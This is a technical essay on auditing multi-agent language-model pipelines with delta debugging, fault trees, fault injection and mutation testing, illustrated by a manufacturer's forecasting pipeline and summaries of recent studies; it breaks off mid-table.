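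*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with three on/off features. The output is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on. If we read an output of 1 as failure, a run with only feature 1 on passes. Turning on either feature 2 or feature 3 makes it fail, so there are two smallest changes, each of size one. But feature 2 causes the failure only because feature 1 is already on. The run passes whether feature 1 is on or off, as long as features 2 and 3 both stay off.

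Ignatiev and colleagues also define an intermediate kind of explanation, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It states which features to change and which to hold fixed so that the new result holds however the other features vary. For the manufacturer, it might state that the comma changes to a dot and the note still doesn't explain its number format, while everything else in the note can vary. That would be more useful in an audit report than one failing note, because it describes a whole class of notes that fail.

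It is hard to prove that a part is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues work with classifiers that have a fixed list of features and that software can analyse exactly. A sales note has no such list. A single note that contains the part and passes refutes the claim, but no number of failing notes can confirm it. In practice, auditors of language models therefore mostly look for changes and failing parts. *DDOR* (2026), for example, starts from harmless prompts that a language model refuses to answer and reduces each one to the fragment that triggers the refusal.

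### Smallest and 1-minimal

*DDOR* uses delta debugging, a family of methods that Zeller helped develop. The paper describes delta debugging as isolating the "smallest set of circumstances" behind a failure, but says that the main algorithm returns a 1-minimal result, which is a different guarantee.

Suppose an input has six items, and the run fails if items 1, 2 and 3 are all present, or if item 5 is present. An auditor deletes items 5, 4 and 6 one at a time, and the run still fails after each deletion because items 1, 2 and 3 remain. Deleting any one of those three makes the run pass, so the set {1, 2, 3} is 1-minimal, but it is three times the size of the smallest trigger, {5}. If the auditor had started by deleting item 1, item 5 would have kept the run failing, and the search would have ended at {5}.

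Zeller and Hildebrandt distinguish three levels of minimality for a failing set:

- It is a global minimum if no failing set has fewer items.
- It is a local minimum if no smaller set inside it fails.
- It is 1-minimal if deleting any single item stops the failure.

The set {1, 2, 3} is both 1-minimal and a local minimum, but a 1-minimal set isn't always a local minimum. Suppose items 4 and 6 are now an opening and a closing quotation mark, and the pipeline stops to ask a person whenever it finds one without the other. From {4, 5, 6}, deleting item 5 removes the cause of the failure, and deleting either quotation mark makes the pipeline stop safely. The set is therefore 1-minimal, but it isn't a local minimum, because deleting both marks leaves {5}, which fails.

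The standard reduction algorithm guarantees only 1-minimality, because checking for anything stronger can take an impractical number of tests. This is usually enough for debugging, since every remaining item matters to the failure, but it is not enough for a safety claim. An auditor who finds {1, 2, 3} and reports that at least three things must go wrong before the pipeline fails is wrong, and repairing item 1 would leave item 5 as dangerous as before.

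### Minimal cut sets

Safety engineers look for all the minimal triggers, not just one. In fault-tree analysis, they start from a failure of the whole system and work backwards to basic events, such as a broken pump, that they do not break down further. An AND gate means that all the events directly below it must happen to cause the event above it, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the system failure, and it is minimal if no smaller set within it would cause the failure on its own.

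*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with a lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish, and the operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act. The minimal cut sets are {electricity} and {public, operator}. The partly repaired pipeline also has one single-event set and one pair, {old forecast} and {dot in the salesperson's note, dot in the manager's note}. In the example with six items, the minimal cut sets are {1, 2, 3} and {5}.

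Engineers can also use a complete list to work out repairs. To make a failing run pass, they must remove at least one item from every minimal cut set present. If these sets are {1, 2, 3} and {5}, the minimal repairs are {1, 5}, {2, 5} and {3, 5}. Ignatiev and colleagues use the same relation between abductive and contrastive explanations, where each minimal set of one kind shares an item with every set of the other kind.

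Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, search a failed multi-agent run for every minimal repair that changes one or two messages. They corrupted messages in a small system with a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the solvers' results. In eight of the 24 test cases, the run succeeded only if both solvers' messages were corrected, so replaying it with one corrected message at a time missed the repair. The experimenters supplied the corrected messages, so the method only finds which messages need correcting.

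#### The smallest set may not be the likeliest

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the cut sets with the fewest events should generally be the most probable. If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of their probabilities, so each added event lowers it. The handbook advises analysts not to pursue combinations of four or more events when the tree already contains smaller ones.

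A large cut set of common events can be more likely than a small one of rare events. Suppose each of the manufacturer's two notes uses a dot in 10 percent of runs, and the memory returns an old forecast once in 1,000 runs. If the notes are independent, both contain dots in 1 percent of runs, ten times as often as the old forecast appears. If the same German office writes both notes, they nearly always use dots together, so both contain dots in close to 10 percent of runs. An auditor who ranked the triggers by number of faults would put the rarer one first.

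#### Where the method fits agents badly

Standard fault trees are monotone. As Caltais and colleagues put it, a failed system remains failed if more failures occur. Agent pipelines can break this rule. Suppose both notes contain dots, and the logistics agent also makes an unrelated mistake and books transport for 400 units. The checking agent now finds that the plans do not match and stops the run, so the additional fault prevents the failure.

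A fault tree also needs a list of basic events. NASA advises analysts to leave out human errors of commission, in which a person takes some unforeseen action, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. The same is true of language-model agents, so a list of cut sets for an agent pipeline is complete only for the faults that somebody thought to include.

Loops are also a problem. When systems A and B send signals to each other, the handbook cuts the loop by counting only B's internal faults as causes of A's failure. If two agents discuss a forecast over several rounds, this rule would leave out errors that grow as the agents repeat them to each other.

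### Triggers that work only some of the time

So far, each set of items has either caused a failure or not. With agents that behave randomly, the auditor compares failure rates over repeated runs, as in the test for a cascade. Let *p*₀ be the probability of failure without the change and *p*₁ the probability with it. The change counts as a trigger if

*p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *d*

where *d* is a threshold that the auditor sets in advance.

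The smallest trigger can depend on the threshold. Suppose the partly repaired pipeline fails in 2 percent of runs with ordinary notes. With a dot in one note, it fails in 12 percent, because the forecasting agent sometimes overlooks the disagreement. With dots in both notes, it fails in 80 percent. One dot is enough to count as a trigger at a threshold of 5 percentage points, but two are needed at a threshold of 50. A report that names a smallest trigger is therefore incomplete if it doesn't give the threshold.

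A change that falls below a threshold when an auditor tests one agent can also exceed it when agents interact. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), language models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. The researchers changed only how the prompt presented a player's strategic persona and measured the average change in cooperation over 30 pairs of runs. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, cooperation fell 75.2 points, from 98.2 percent to 23.0 percent. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the average size of the shift was 27.1 points.

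Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues measured cooperation, but an auditor can apply the same calculation to a failure rate.

With few replays, chance can produce a false result. Li and colleagues count a repair as successful if the run succeeds in at least two of three replays. A repair that works 30 percent of the time would meet that standard in 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 percent of tests. Li and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which should have reduced this risk in their experiment. An auditor of a less predictable system would need more replays.

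### Harmless rewordings that change a decision

A system can remain unstable even after its randomness is removed. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) built committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and then chose one of three options. The agents ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was set to always output its highest-scoring next token. The researchers also fixed the hardware and software settings, so repeating a run produced exactly the same result.

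The committees then received 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios. One was the original, ten were rephrasings written by an AI, and nine changed only the formatting. People checked that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints. Even so, the committees often reached different decisions on different versions of the same scenario.

Shimao and colleagues define the fragility of a decision as one minus the share of versions that lead to the most common choice. If the most common choice wins in 8 of 20 versions, fragility is 0.60. Some of this fragility was already present when the agents judged the question once, independently, and discussion often increased it.

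These rewordings fit the idea of a smallest change, though the experiment did not search for one. A rewording may alter dozens of words and still have a size of zero if the auditor measures size by the change in meaning. The idea of a smallest failing part does not fit, because every version contains the same facts and the auditor cannot isolate one as the trigger by deleting the others.

It is also unclear which version fails, because a trigger turns a pass into a failure and the policy questions have no agreed right answer. If one wording leads to option A and another to option B, either could be called the failure. The original wording has no special status, and most other wordings might lead to a different decision. An auditor can avoid the problem with a contract that compares pairs of runs and requires two versions with the same meaning to lead to the same decision. The trigger is then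 the difference between the two wordings, and neither wording is wrong by itself.

### Changes inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can change the model's internal state without altering the input. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) again studied a five-agent committee that always picked the highest-scoring next token. At some points the top two tokens had nearly the same score, and at others the first was well ahead. They briefly shifted the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates those scores, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

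The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 percent) at near-tied tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at clear ones. One eighth of the trials were controls with no shift, so the rate for actual shifts at near-tied tokens was 13.5 percent. Some shifts were as large as the full length of the hidden state, but without the two largest sizes, there were still 142 changes at near-tied tokens and none at clear ones.

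The direction of the shift also mattered in a separate test. Shifts that narrowed the gap between the top two tokens changed the text 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for shifts that widened it. The main trials all came from five model calls, so they are much weaker evidence about other prompts than their number suggests. In five further policy scenarios, the text changed in 14.9 percent of trials where the top two tokens were nearly tied and 0.16 percent where one clearly led.

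A changed token often leaves the final decision unchanged. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai took 15 of the runs in which the text had changed at a near-tied token and let the committee continue to the end. The wording remained different in all 15. An agent's stated preferences or the decision later changed in four, and the final decision was different in three. All 16 control runs without a shift reproduced the original exactly.

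The three cases prove that a tiny internal change can alter the outcome. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose runs whose text had already changed. The experiment also didn't compare the committee with a matching single agent, so it can't show whether a committee makes the problem worse.

These triggers shift the hidden state without changing the input, so their size is zero if measured in characters. The natural measure is the length of the shift relative to the hidden state, which an auditor with only black-box access could not calculate. The shifts don't imitate any known disturbance, such as a difference between two types of hardware, but they are useful for finding the points where a run could easily have turned out differently.

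### The rewording or the fragility

Whether a harmless rewording is a fault depends on how "fault" is defined. *SSCBench* (2026), a fault-injection benchmark for agents that use tools, builds each injected fault around a false statement that the agent could refute from other evidence. A faithful rewording contains no false statement, so it would not be a fault by this definition. The dot in "105.000" would not be one either, since the number is correct in the format the salesperson uses.

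The vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues fits both cases better. The system's sensitivity to wording is a dormant fault, and the rewording activates it, so a harmless edit can be a trigger without being a fault. This distinction affects the repair, because a company could ask its sales staff to avoid dots, but it cannot ask everyone who writes to a committee of agents to avoid every wording that might change the verdict.

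An auditor can test how specific the weakness is by trying many harmless variants. Suppose the manufacturer's pipeline fails on 8 of 20 versions of the sales note. If those eight are exactly the versions with dots, the dot is a useful clue, and a better number reader should fix the problem. If the eight have nothing in common, the share of variants that fail is more informative than the smallest edit that causes a failure, and engineers may have to change how the agents interact. In a related experiment with commercial models, Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments the agents could remember from 15 to 3, and repeated runs diverged more slowly in all four scenarios.

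Some fragility may be tolerable, because a committee that switches between two about equally good policies may do little harm. Neither study measured whether the changed decisions were worse. But a person whose application depends on such a committee could reasonably object if the outcome depended on formatting. The manufacturer's case leaves no such doubt, because 105 units is wrong however the salesperson writes the number.

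## Injecting faults to find triggers

Once an auditor has chosen a measure of size, they can start searching for triggers from a run that passes. They introduce a fault on purpose, rerun the pipeline and check whether it now breaks a contract. Engineers used this technique, called fault injection, on hardware and computer networks long before anyone built pipelines from language models. Injecting a fault is usually easy, but choosing which faults to inject, at which steps and in which combinations, is harder because 20 possible faults already make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

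### The cheapest schedule of faults

Paduraru and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. A schedule δ lists what the auditor changes at each step of a run, from δ₀ at the start to δₙ at the end, and many of its entries can be empty. Each change has a cost, the weighted sum of changed tokens, boundary faults and strength of distortion that they use to measure size. The auditor looks for the schedule with the lowest total

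cost(δ₀) + cost(δ₁) + … + cost(δₙ)

among those that make the run break at least one contract and cost no more than a budget *B*. Without a budget, an auditor could break any pipeline by replacing all its inputs with nonsense.

Suppose a changed token counts as 1 and a boundary fault as 5. In the partly repaired pipeline, dots in both notes then total 2, and an old forecast from memory totals 5. With a limit of 10, both triggers are allowed, and the search returns the dots because their total is smaller. With a limit of 1, the search finds nothing, but the pipeline is no safer than before.

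Because agents behave randomly, an auditor could instead look for the cheapest schedule that raises the failure rate by at least the threshold *d*.

Paduraru and colleagues allow changes in four places:

| Place | Changes the auditor may make | Example for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Rephrase, reorder, add ambiguity or insert distracting text | A dot replaces the comma in a sales note |
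| External services | Delay, drop, corrupt or return out-of-date responses | The truck-booking service times out |
| Retrieval | Reorder, duplicate or cut short the documents found | Last year's sales report appears above this year's |
| Memory | Insert or reorder notes, cut them short or make two writes collide | Two agents save a forecast at once and one overwrites the other |

For faults in services, retrieval and memory, they also define a containment condition. The system must detect the fault within a set number of steps, respond within a further set number, for example by retrying or asking a person, and still produce a final answer that satisfies the contracts. A booking timeout that the logistics agent notices and retries is contained. No agent notices the old forecast, so that fault is not contained. This would be true even if last quarter's forecast were also 105,000, because the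 schedule would then be right only by luck.

When the search finds a failure, the auditor saves the random seed, tool results, retrieved documents and fault schedule. Engineers can use this replay record to rerun the case after a repair, although replays by Luan and colleagues showed that stored results don't guarantee the same failure.

Since Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, it remains unknown how close a practical search would come to the cheapest schedule.

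### Choosing what to try next

The simplest method is random search. The auditor randomly picks a fault schedule within the budget, runs it, checks the contracts and repeats. If there are 20 possible faults and the only trigger is one specific pair, a randomly chosen pair has a 1 in 190 chance of being that trigger.

Beam search builds combinations gradually. The auditor tests each of the 20 faults alone, scores each run by how close it came to failing, keeps the three highest-scoring faults and tests each of them with every other fault. That takes at most 20 + 3 × 19 = 77 tests. But it finds the pair only if a single dot scores well. A single dot makes the forecasting agent notice a disagreement and stop safely, so if the score counts only broken contracts, the dot scores zero and the auditor will probably discard it. The score has to include some earlier sign of trouble, such as the forecasting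 agent reading 105 in one of the notes.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of schedules. In each round, the auditor discards the lowest-scoring ones and makes new ones by changing the rest at random or combining parts of two. For example, a new schedule might take the dot in the salesperson's note from one schedule and the dot in the manager's note from another. This method needs an informative score for the same reason.

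Learned search uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the next fault during the run. The program receives a summary of each step, with details such as which service an agent called and which contracts passed. This method suits failures that develop in stages. Paduraru and colleagues propose a reward equal to the severity of the broken contracts minus a multiple of the cost, with a further penalty for schedules whose results vary between replays.

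That reward does not always favour the smallest trigger. Suppose each broken contract is worth 3 points and each unit of cost subtracts 1. A schedule that costs 1 and breaks one contract earns 2 points, while a schedule that costs 2 and breaks two contracts earns 4. The program would learn to choose the larger schedule, so the auditor would still have to shrink the schedules it finds. The penalty for varying results also steers the search away from faults that cause a failure only sometimes, and those faults may matter in real use.

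Feedback-guided searches have been tried on real agent applications. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a pipeline's source code and lists what the agents are supposed to do and the orders in which they can interact. The tool then makes random changes, giving priority to those that produced new behaviour. On 16 open-source applications, it exercised 96.9 percent of the listed interactions between agents, compared with 87.4 percent for the best alternative, and found 56 previously unknown failures specific to multi-agent systems. The other tools found only two to six crashes.

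The search probably explains only part of that difference. Within single agents, the tools covered almost the same share of behaviour, 91.1 and 90.1 percent. FLARE also uses language models to check the logs for failures, including those that don't crash anything. In one application that makes videos, the last agent had to speak twice in a row to finish, but the settings didn't allow it, so the agents kept looping. FLARE also changes the agents' definitions and starting order, so some of its tests cover pipelines that nobody runs.

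### Working back from a success

All these methods can waste tests on faults that could not have affected the result. Peter Alvaro, Joshua Rosen and Joseph Hellerstein proposed a way to avoid this in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015). They start from a successful result and reason back to the faults that could have prevented it. The lineage of a result is the record of all the data and computations that contributed to it. The search has four steps:

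1. Record the lineage of a successful run.
2. Use a logic solver to find a set of faults that would have blocked every known way of reaching the result.
3. Inject those faults and run the system again.
4. If the run fails, report the faults as a trigger. If it succeeds, the system must have reached the result in a way that was not yet known, so add that way to the record and return to step 2.

The search ends when it finds a failure or has no sets of faults left to try. It is based on the idea that a system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to get a result, so each test either finds a failure or reveals a backup.

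In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to Netflix. Their main example was the request that starts the application and loads a member's first list of videos. Testing every combination of faults would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments, but the lineage-driven search took just under 200. It found 11 critical failures, several of which occurred only when faults were combined.

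One experiment disabled a cache that held the list of videos. The request still succeeded because other services built the list from scratch. After that, the search disabled the cache only together with one of the services that could replace it.

An auditor could apply the same reasoning to the manufacturer. Suppose there are four possible faults: a dot in the salesperson's note, a dot in the manager's note, an old forecast from memory, and a slow reply from the truck-booking service. They make 15 combinations. In a successful run, the production agent scheduled 105,000 units because the memory returned that figure. The memory held it because the forecasting agent had saved it, and the forecasting agent had saved it because the two notes agreed. The booking service contributed nothing to the schedule, so the auditor leaves it out and runs four tests:

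| Faults injected | Result |
|---|---|
| Old forecast from memory | 80,000 units scheduled, a failure |
| Dot in the salesperson's note | The pipeline stops and asks a person |
| Dot in the manager's note | The pipeline stops and asks a person |
| Dots in both notes | 105 units scheduled, a failure |

Each of the other 11 combinations either contains a trigger that the auditor has already found or includes the slow reply.

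This saves tests only if the lineage is right, which is harder to ensure with agents than with ordinary software. A logistics agent that gets no reply from the booking service might ask the production agent to cut the schedule, even though nothing in the successful run showed that connection. The kind of fault also matters. Alvaro and colleagues disabled services, and a second source protects better against losing the first than against wrong information, because an agent that receives two different figures still has to decide which to believe.

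### Faults in messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, which ran 100 tasks, from online shopping to software repair, on three models and three arrangements of agents. Software between the agents intercepted messages and delayed, dropped, shortened or altered them, or replaced them with old ones. It did this at three points: when an agent requested work, when a result came back from a tool or website, and when one agent handed its evidence to the agent that would check it or make the decision. In the fault-free runs, messages passed through the same software unchanged.

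The researchers injected 15,882 faults, and 80.2 percent of those runs failed. Some of the tasks would have failed anyway, so it is fairer to count only those that succeeded in the matching run without a fault. The faults made about 97 percent of these tasks fail when the agents worked in a chain or under a supervisor. In a third arrangement, where the working agent also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent, the faults made 37 to 62 percent fail, depending on the model.

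The direct connection helped only with faults in the evidence handoff. When the handoff message was lost, the direct connection raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points over the chain. When the fault came earlier, the difference was less than one point, because both connections then carried the same damaged information or none at all. In a smaller test, the researchers let the fault reach every path that carried the evidence, and the advantage disappeared. The result therefore depends heavily on a second path that the faults in the main experiment did not reach.

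The failure rates also depend on a strict definition of success. For some tasks, the final answer had to be both correct and based on the expected evidence. In one run, a message was missing three pieces of evidence, and the checking agent accepted it anyway. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. That standard is reasonable for an audit, but a customer might not have noticed anything wrong.

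Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if, after the fault, no agent rejects the message and the run does not stop early. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7 percent were silent. The share was 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing and 26.3 percent when its content was wrong. No failure was silent when the evidence never arrived or came too late.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a test tool that changes the responses agents receive from their tools, shows a similar pattern. Across five combinations of model and method, agents passed 92 percent of tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but only 48 percent of those in which it returned poor data. For the manufacturer, a missing forecast would probably stop the run, but a forecast of 105 looks like any other.

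The most damaging kind of fault depended on the task. In the arrangement with the direct connection, altered content caused 99.6 percent of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1 percent of software-repair runs. Missing content caused 53 percent of the shopping runs and all of the software-repair runs to fail. An auditor therefore can't assume that a ranking of faults from one kind of task holds for another.

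#### What a delay of one second can do

Some faults delay messages without changing their content. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that records traces and injects faults at the same points. It can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents, and it can make tools and models respond late, return errors or produce garbled output. The trace marks each injected fault and the rule that caused it, so an auditor can compare a faulty run with a normal one step by step.

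They tested it by adding a single one-second delay to runs of 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task, and measuring the extra running time. In a simple pipeline with two agents, a delay in a model call added 1.05 seconds on average, and a delay in a message added 1.30. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2 seconds.

The delay probably did not cause all of the extra time. The medians in ChatDev were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few very long runs must account for much of the averages. ChatDev's agents can also take more or fewer turns on the same task by chance. Seyedghorban and colleagues do not report how much two sets of fault-free runs would differ, so ordinary variation could explain a large part of the extra time.

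### Faults in the pipeline's design

The auditor can also inject faults into the pipeline's definition, for example by changing which agents may use which tools or who passes work to whom. These faults mainly serve to check how well the auditor's tests detect defects, as in mutation testing. There, an engineer makes many copies of a program, each with one small defect, and counts how many of these mutants the existing tests detect.

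Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied mutation testing to ten workflows. They created 1,084 mutants, or altered versions of the workflows, using 14 kinds of change, such as removing a handoff, giving an agent the wrong tool, lifting a ban on a tool or deleting an agent's instructions. They tested the mutants in 29,601 agent runs. They ran each test three times per mutant and counted the mutant as detected if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour.

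They compared three small sets of tests, each imitating a common way of testing. One resembled a developer's quick checks, one was a random 10 percent sample of all the tests they had, and one checked whether agents could complete their tasks. The percentages show how many of the detectable mutants each set caught, depending on what counted as a difference:

| Set of tests | Different tools or handoffs | Different outcome or order of steps | Forbidden tool call succeeds |
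|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's checks | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random sample | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Task completion | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

A full set, with a test for every agent, permission, ban and handoff, caught 100 percent of detectable mutants. This score was guaranteed, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as detectable only if one of those tests detected it. The full set is much larger than the others, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from choosing better tests and how much from running more of them. All the runs used one model, GPT-4.1 mini, and one agent framework.

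The three small sets did worst on mutants that removed a ban on a tool, detecting between 19 and 28 percent of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute this to agents seldom trying a forbidden action even when they can. But in their setup, removing a ban without granting permission left the tool unusable, so these mutants never led to a forbidden call. Changing a ban into a permission is more dangerous, and the small sets detected between 49 and 62 percent of those mutants by their outcome or order of steps.

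Ordinary tests miss such faults because they check whether agents can do what they should, and extra permissions don't prevent that. Suppose an update allows the manufacturer's logistics agent to send orders as well as draft them. Tests of whether it drafts orders correctly will still pass. To find the fault, the auditor needs a test that tells the agent to send an order and checks whether the software blocks the order.

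### When an injection test is valid

A scheduled fault may never reach the agent. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faults, but in 318 cases the run ended before the fault was due, and they excluded those runs. An auditor who counted them as passes would make the pipeline look safer than it is, especially if the faults were due late in long runs. A fault can also disable the system that reports errors. This happened at Netflix, so Alvaro and colleagues treated missing reports as failures until someone had investigated them.

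Even when the fault arrives, the result can be easy to misread. In one *SSCBench* test, an agent changes an airline booking and the tool reports success, but the booking stays as it was. The agent can discover this by rereading the booking. In 101 of 141 runs, or 72 percent, the agent relied on the false report. This figure does not measure how often agents ignore evidence against what a tool tells them, because in only 17 of those 101 runs had the agent seen the unchanged booking before it first used the false report. In 27 it saw the booking afterwards, and in 57 it never did.

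The models differed mostly in whether they reread the booking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never did, and it relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking from the interface's wording, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

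A valid injection test therefore has to record more than the fault and the final result:

- what the auditor planned to inject, and what the agent actually received
- the result of a matching run without the fault
- when the agent first used the false information, and whether it had already seen evidence against it
- whether the agent later changed its mind, and whether anyone undid the effects of what it had done by then
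- the replay record

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) is a benchmark with ten kinds of fault in five agent systems. It provides the matching runs by giving faulty and fault-free runs the same input. The timing is harder to obtain because someone has to read the trace and decide when an agent began to rely on a claim. *SSCBench* compared automated judges with human reviewers on this task. One language model, given a description of the fault and what would refute it, still reported reliance in 16 of 20 faulty runs where the human reviewers had found none. In the cases where reliance did occur, the model identified the exact step at which it began only 49 percent of the time.

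A carefully recorded fault may still not resemble anything that happens in practice. Zhou and colleagues checked this for network problems by disturbing the connection itself in 3,600 runs and observing what reached the agents. They recorded no effect on the messages in 36 percent of the runs. Corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, probably because network software detects and resends damaged packets. Altering a message's content is therefore a poor way to simulate a bad connection, though it may work well for simulating an agent that misread a number.

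Auditors have little to compare most other faults with. Reid and colleagues noted in 2025 that few data existed on failures of agent systems in real use, partly because companies want to protect their reputations. Until more companies publish such failures, an auditor can at least take faults from the audited company's own records. The manufacturer, for example, could collect the number formats its offices have used in past sales notes and inject those first.

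## Reducing a failing input to its necessary parts

An input that makes a pipeline fail usually contains a lot that has nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes those parts automatically. Its main algorithm, ddmin, which Zeller and Hildebrandt published in 2002, needs an input that divides into separate items, such as sentences, messages or injected faults, and a test that decides whether a run fails. It works as follows:

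1. Split the input into *k* pieces of about equal size, starting with *k* = 2.
2. Test each piece by itself. If one still fails, keep only that piece and return to step 1 with *k* = 2.
3. If none does, remove one piece at a time and test what remains. If a remainder still fails, keep it and return to step 1 with one piece fewer, but at least two.
4. If no remainder fails either, double *k*, up to one piece per item, and return to step 1.
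5. Stop when every piece is a single item and no test fails.

The result is 1-minimal, because the last round covers the removal of every remaining item.

### Sixteen tests on a sales note

Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting agent now stops and asks a person about any figure far below last year's sales. An eight-sentence note still causes a failure. Sentence 3 gives the expected demand as "105.000 units", and the agent skips the question because sentence 6 mentions that head office has approved the figures. The pipeline schedules 105 units only when the note contains both sentences. Otherwise it stops and asks, which counts as a pass. The auditor knows only that the whole note fails.

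| Test | Sentences kept | Result | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass | Splits the note into four pieces |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Pass | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | Pass | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | Pass | Removes one piece at a time |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fail | Drops 1 and 2, continues with three pieces |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Pass | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Fail | Drops 7 and 8, then splits into single sentences |
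| 10 | 3 | Pass | |
| 11 | 4 | Pass | |
| 12 | 5 | Pass | |
| 13 | 6 | Pass | Removes one sentence at a time |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Pass | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Fail | Drops 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Fail | Drops 5 and stops |

The table leaves out repeated tests because the software can store each result and look it up. It stops after test 16 because tests 10 and 13 already showed that neither sentence causes the failure alone.

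Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a manuscript version of the 2002 paper, gives a worst case of *n*² + 3*n* tests for an input of *n* items. The algorithm can run 4*n* tests splitting the input down to single items without finding anything to remove. It then runs up to *n*² − *n* more if, in each round, only the last removal it tries preserves the failure. In the best case, one item causes the failure and every set that contains it fails, so the algorithm becomes a binary search and needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests. These limits are 88 and 6 tests for eight items, and 1,051,648 and 20 for 1,024 items.

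The number of tests needed to reduce real inputs varies widely. Zeller reduced a million random characters that crashed a plotting program to a single character in 24 tests. Another program, FLEX, crashed only on strings of at least 2,121 characters. The algorithm reached 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove the last unnecessary character.

The same algorithm can find what prevents a failure if the auditor swaps the two results of the test. Zeller had a C program that crashed a compiler, but the crash disappeared when he switched on all 31 options that affect optimisation. He searched for a minimal set of options that prevented the crash and found a single option in seven tests. After removing it from the list, he found another in seven more. An auditor could search an agent's instructions in the same way for the sentence that keeps the agent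 safe.

Developers also use delta debugging to shorten prompts that already work. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies the method to the description of an agent's skill, which is a package of instructions for one kind of task. It removes clauses from the description as long as the agent still picks the right skill. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies the method to the worked examples in a prompt.

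### Three assumptions that agents break

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list three assumptions behind delta debugging:

- **Monotone:** adding items to a failing input never makes it pass.
- **Unambiguous:** if two sets of items both fail, the items they have in common also fail.
- **Consistent:** every test gives a definite pass or fail.

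Monotonicity does not hold when a second fault hides the first. Suppose sentence 7 of the sales note gives the delivery date as 31 June, and sentence 8 corrects it. With sentence 7 but not sentence 8, the pipeline stops to ask about the date and never schedules anything. So although sentences 3 and 6 fail together, adding sentence 7 makes the input pass. An auditor who relied on monotonicity would then wrongly rule out every subset of those three sentences, including the pair that fails.

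Ambiguity can arise when deleting one sentence changes the meaning of the next. For example, a note might read: "The next figure is last quarter's. Demand is 80,000 units. For next quarter, plan for 105.000." The pipeline reads the dot as a decimal point and schedules 105 units. If the algorithm deletes the first and last sentences, the agent takes 80,000 for the forecast, and the schedule is wrong again. The second and third sentences each cause a failure alone, but they have nothing in common. Depending on how it splits the note, the algorithm can end with the second sentence, which is unrelated to the dot that caused the original failure.

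The auditor can avoid that mistake by testing for the original failure, a schedule of 105 units, rather than any wrong schedule. Zeller measured the difference on TROFF, a text-formatting program. One random input shrank to 3 characters when any crash counted, but only to 393 when the program had to crash at the same point in its code, so the 3 characters had probably caused a different crash. A test that required every agent to write exactly the same messages as before would be too strict, because the auditor could remove almost nothing.

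Consistency does not hold because the same note can fail on one run and pass on the next. This is more serious than the other two problems. The algorithm still guarantees 1-minimality when the input is ambiguous or not monotone, because that guarantee depends only on the final round of removals. But if a single run decides each test, chance can make a necessary sentence look removable.

### Repeating each test

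Suppose the note fails in 80 percent of runs when it contains both sentences and in 5 percent when it doesn't. The auditor runs each test several times and records a failure if most of the runs fail. In the reduction above, 4 of the 16 tests should fail and 12 should pass:

| Runs per test | Chance of missing a failure | Chance of a false failure | Chance that all 16 results are right | Total runs |
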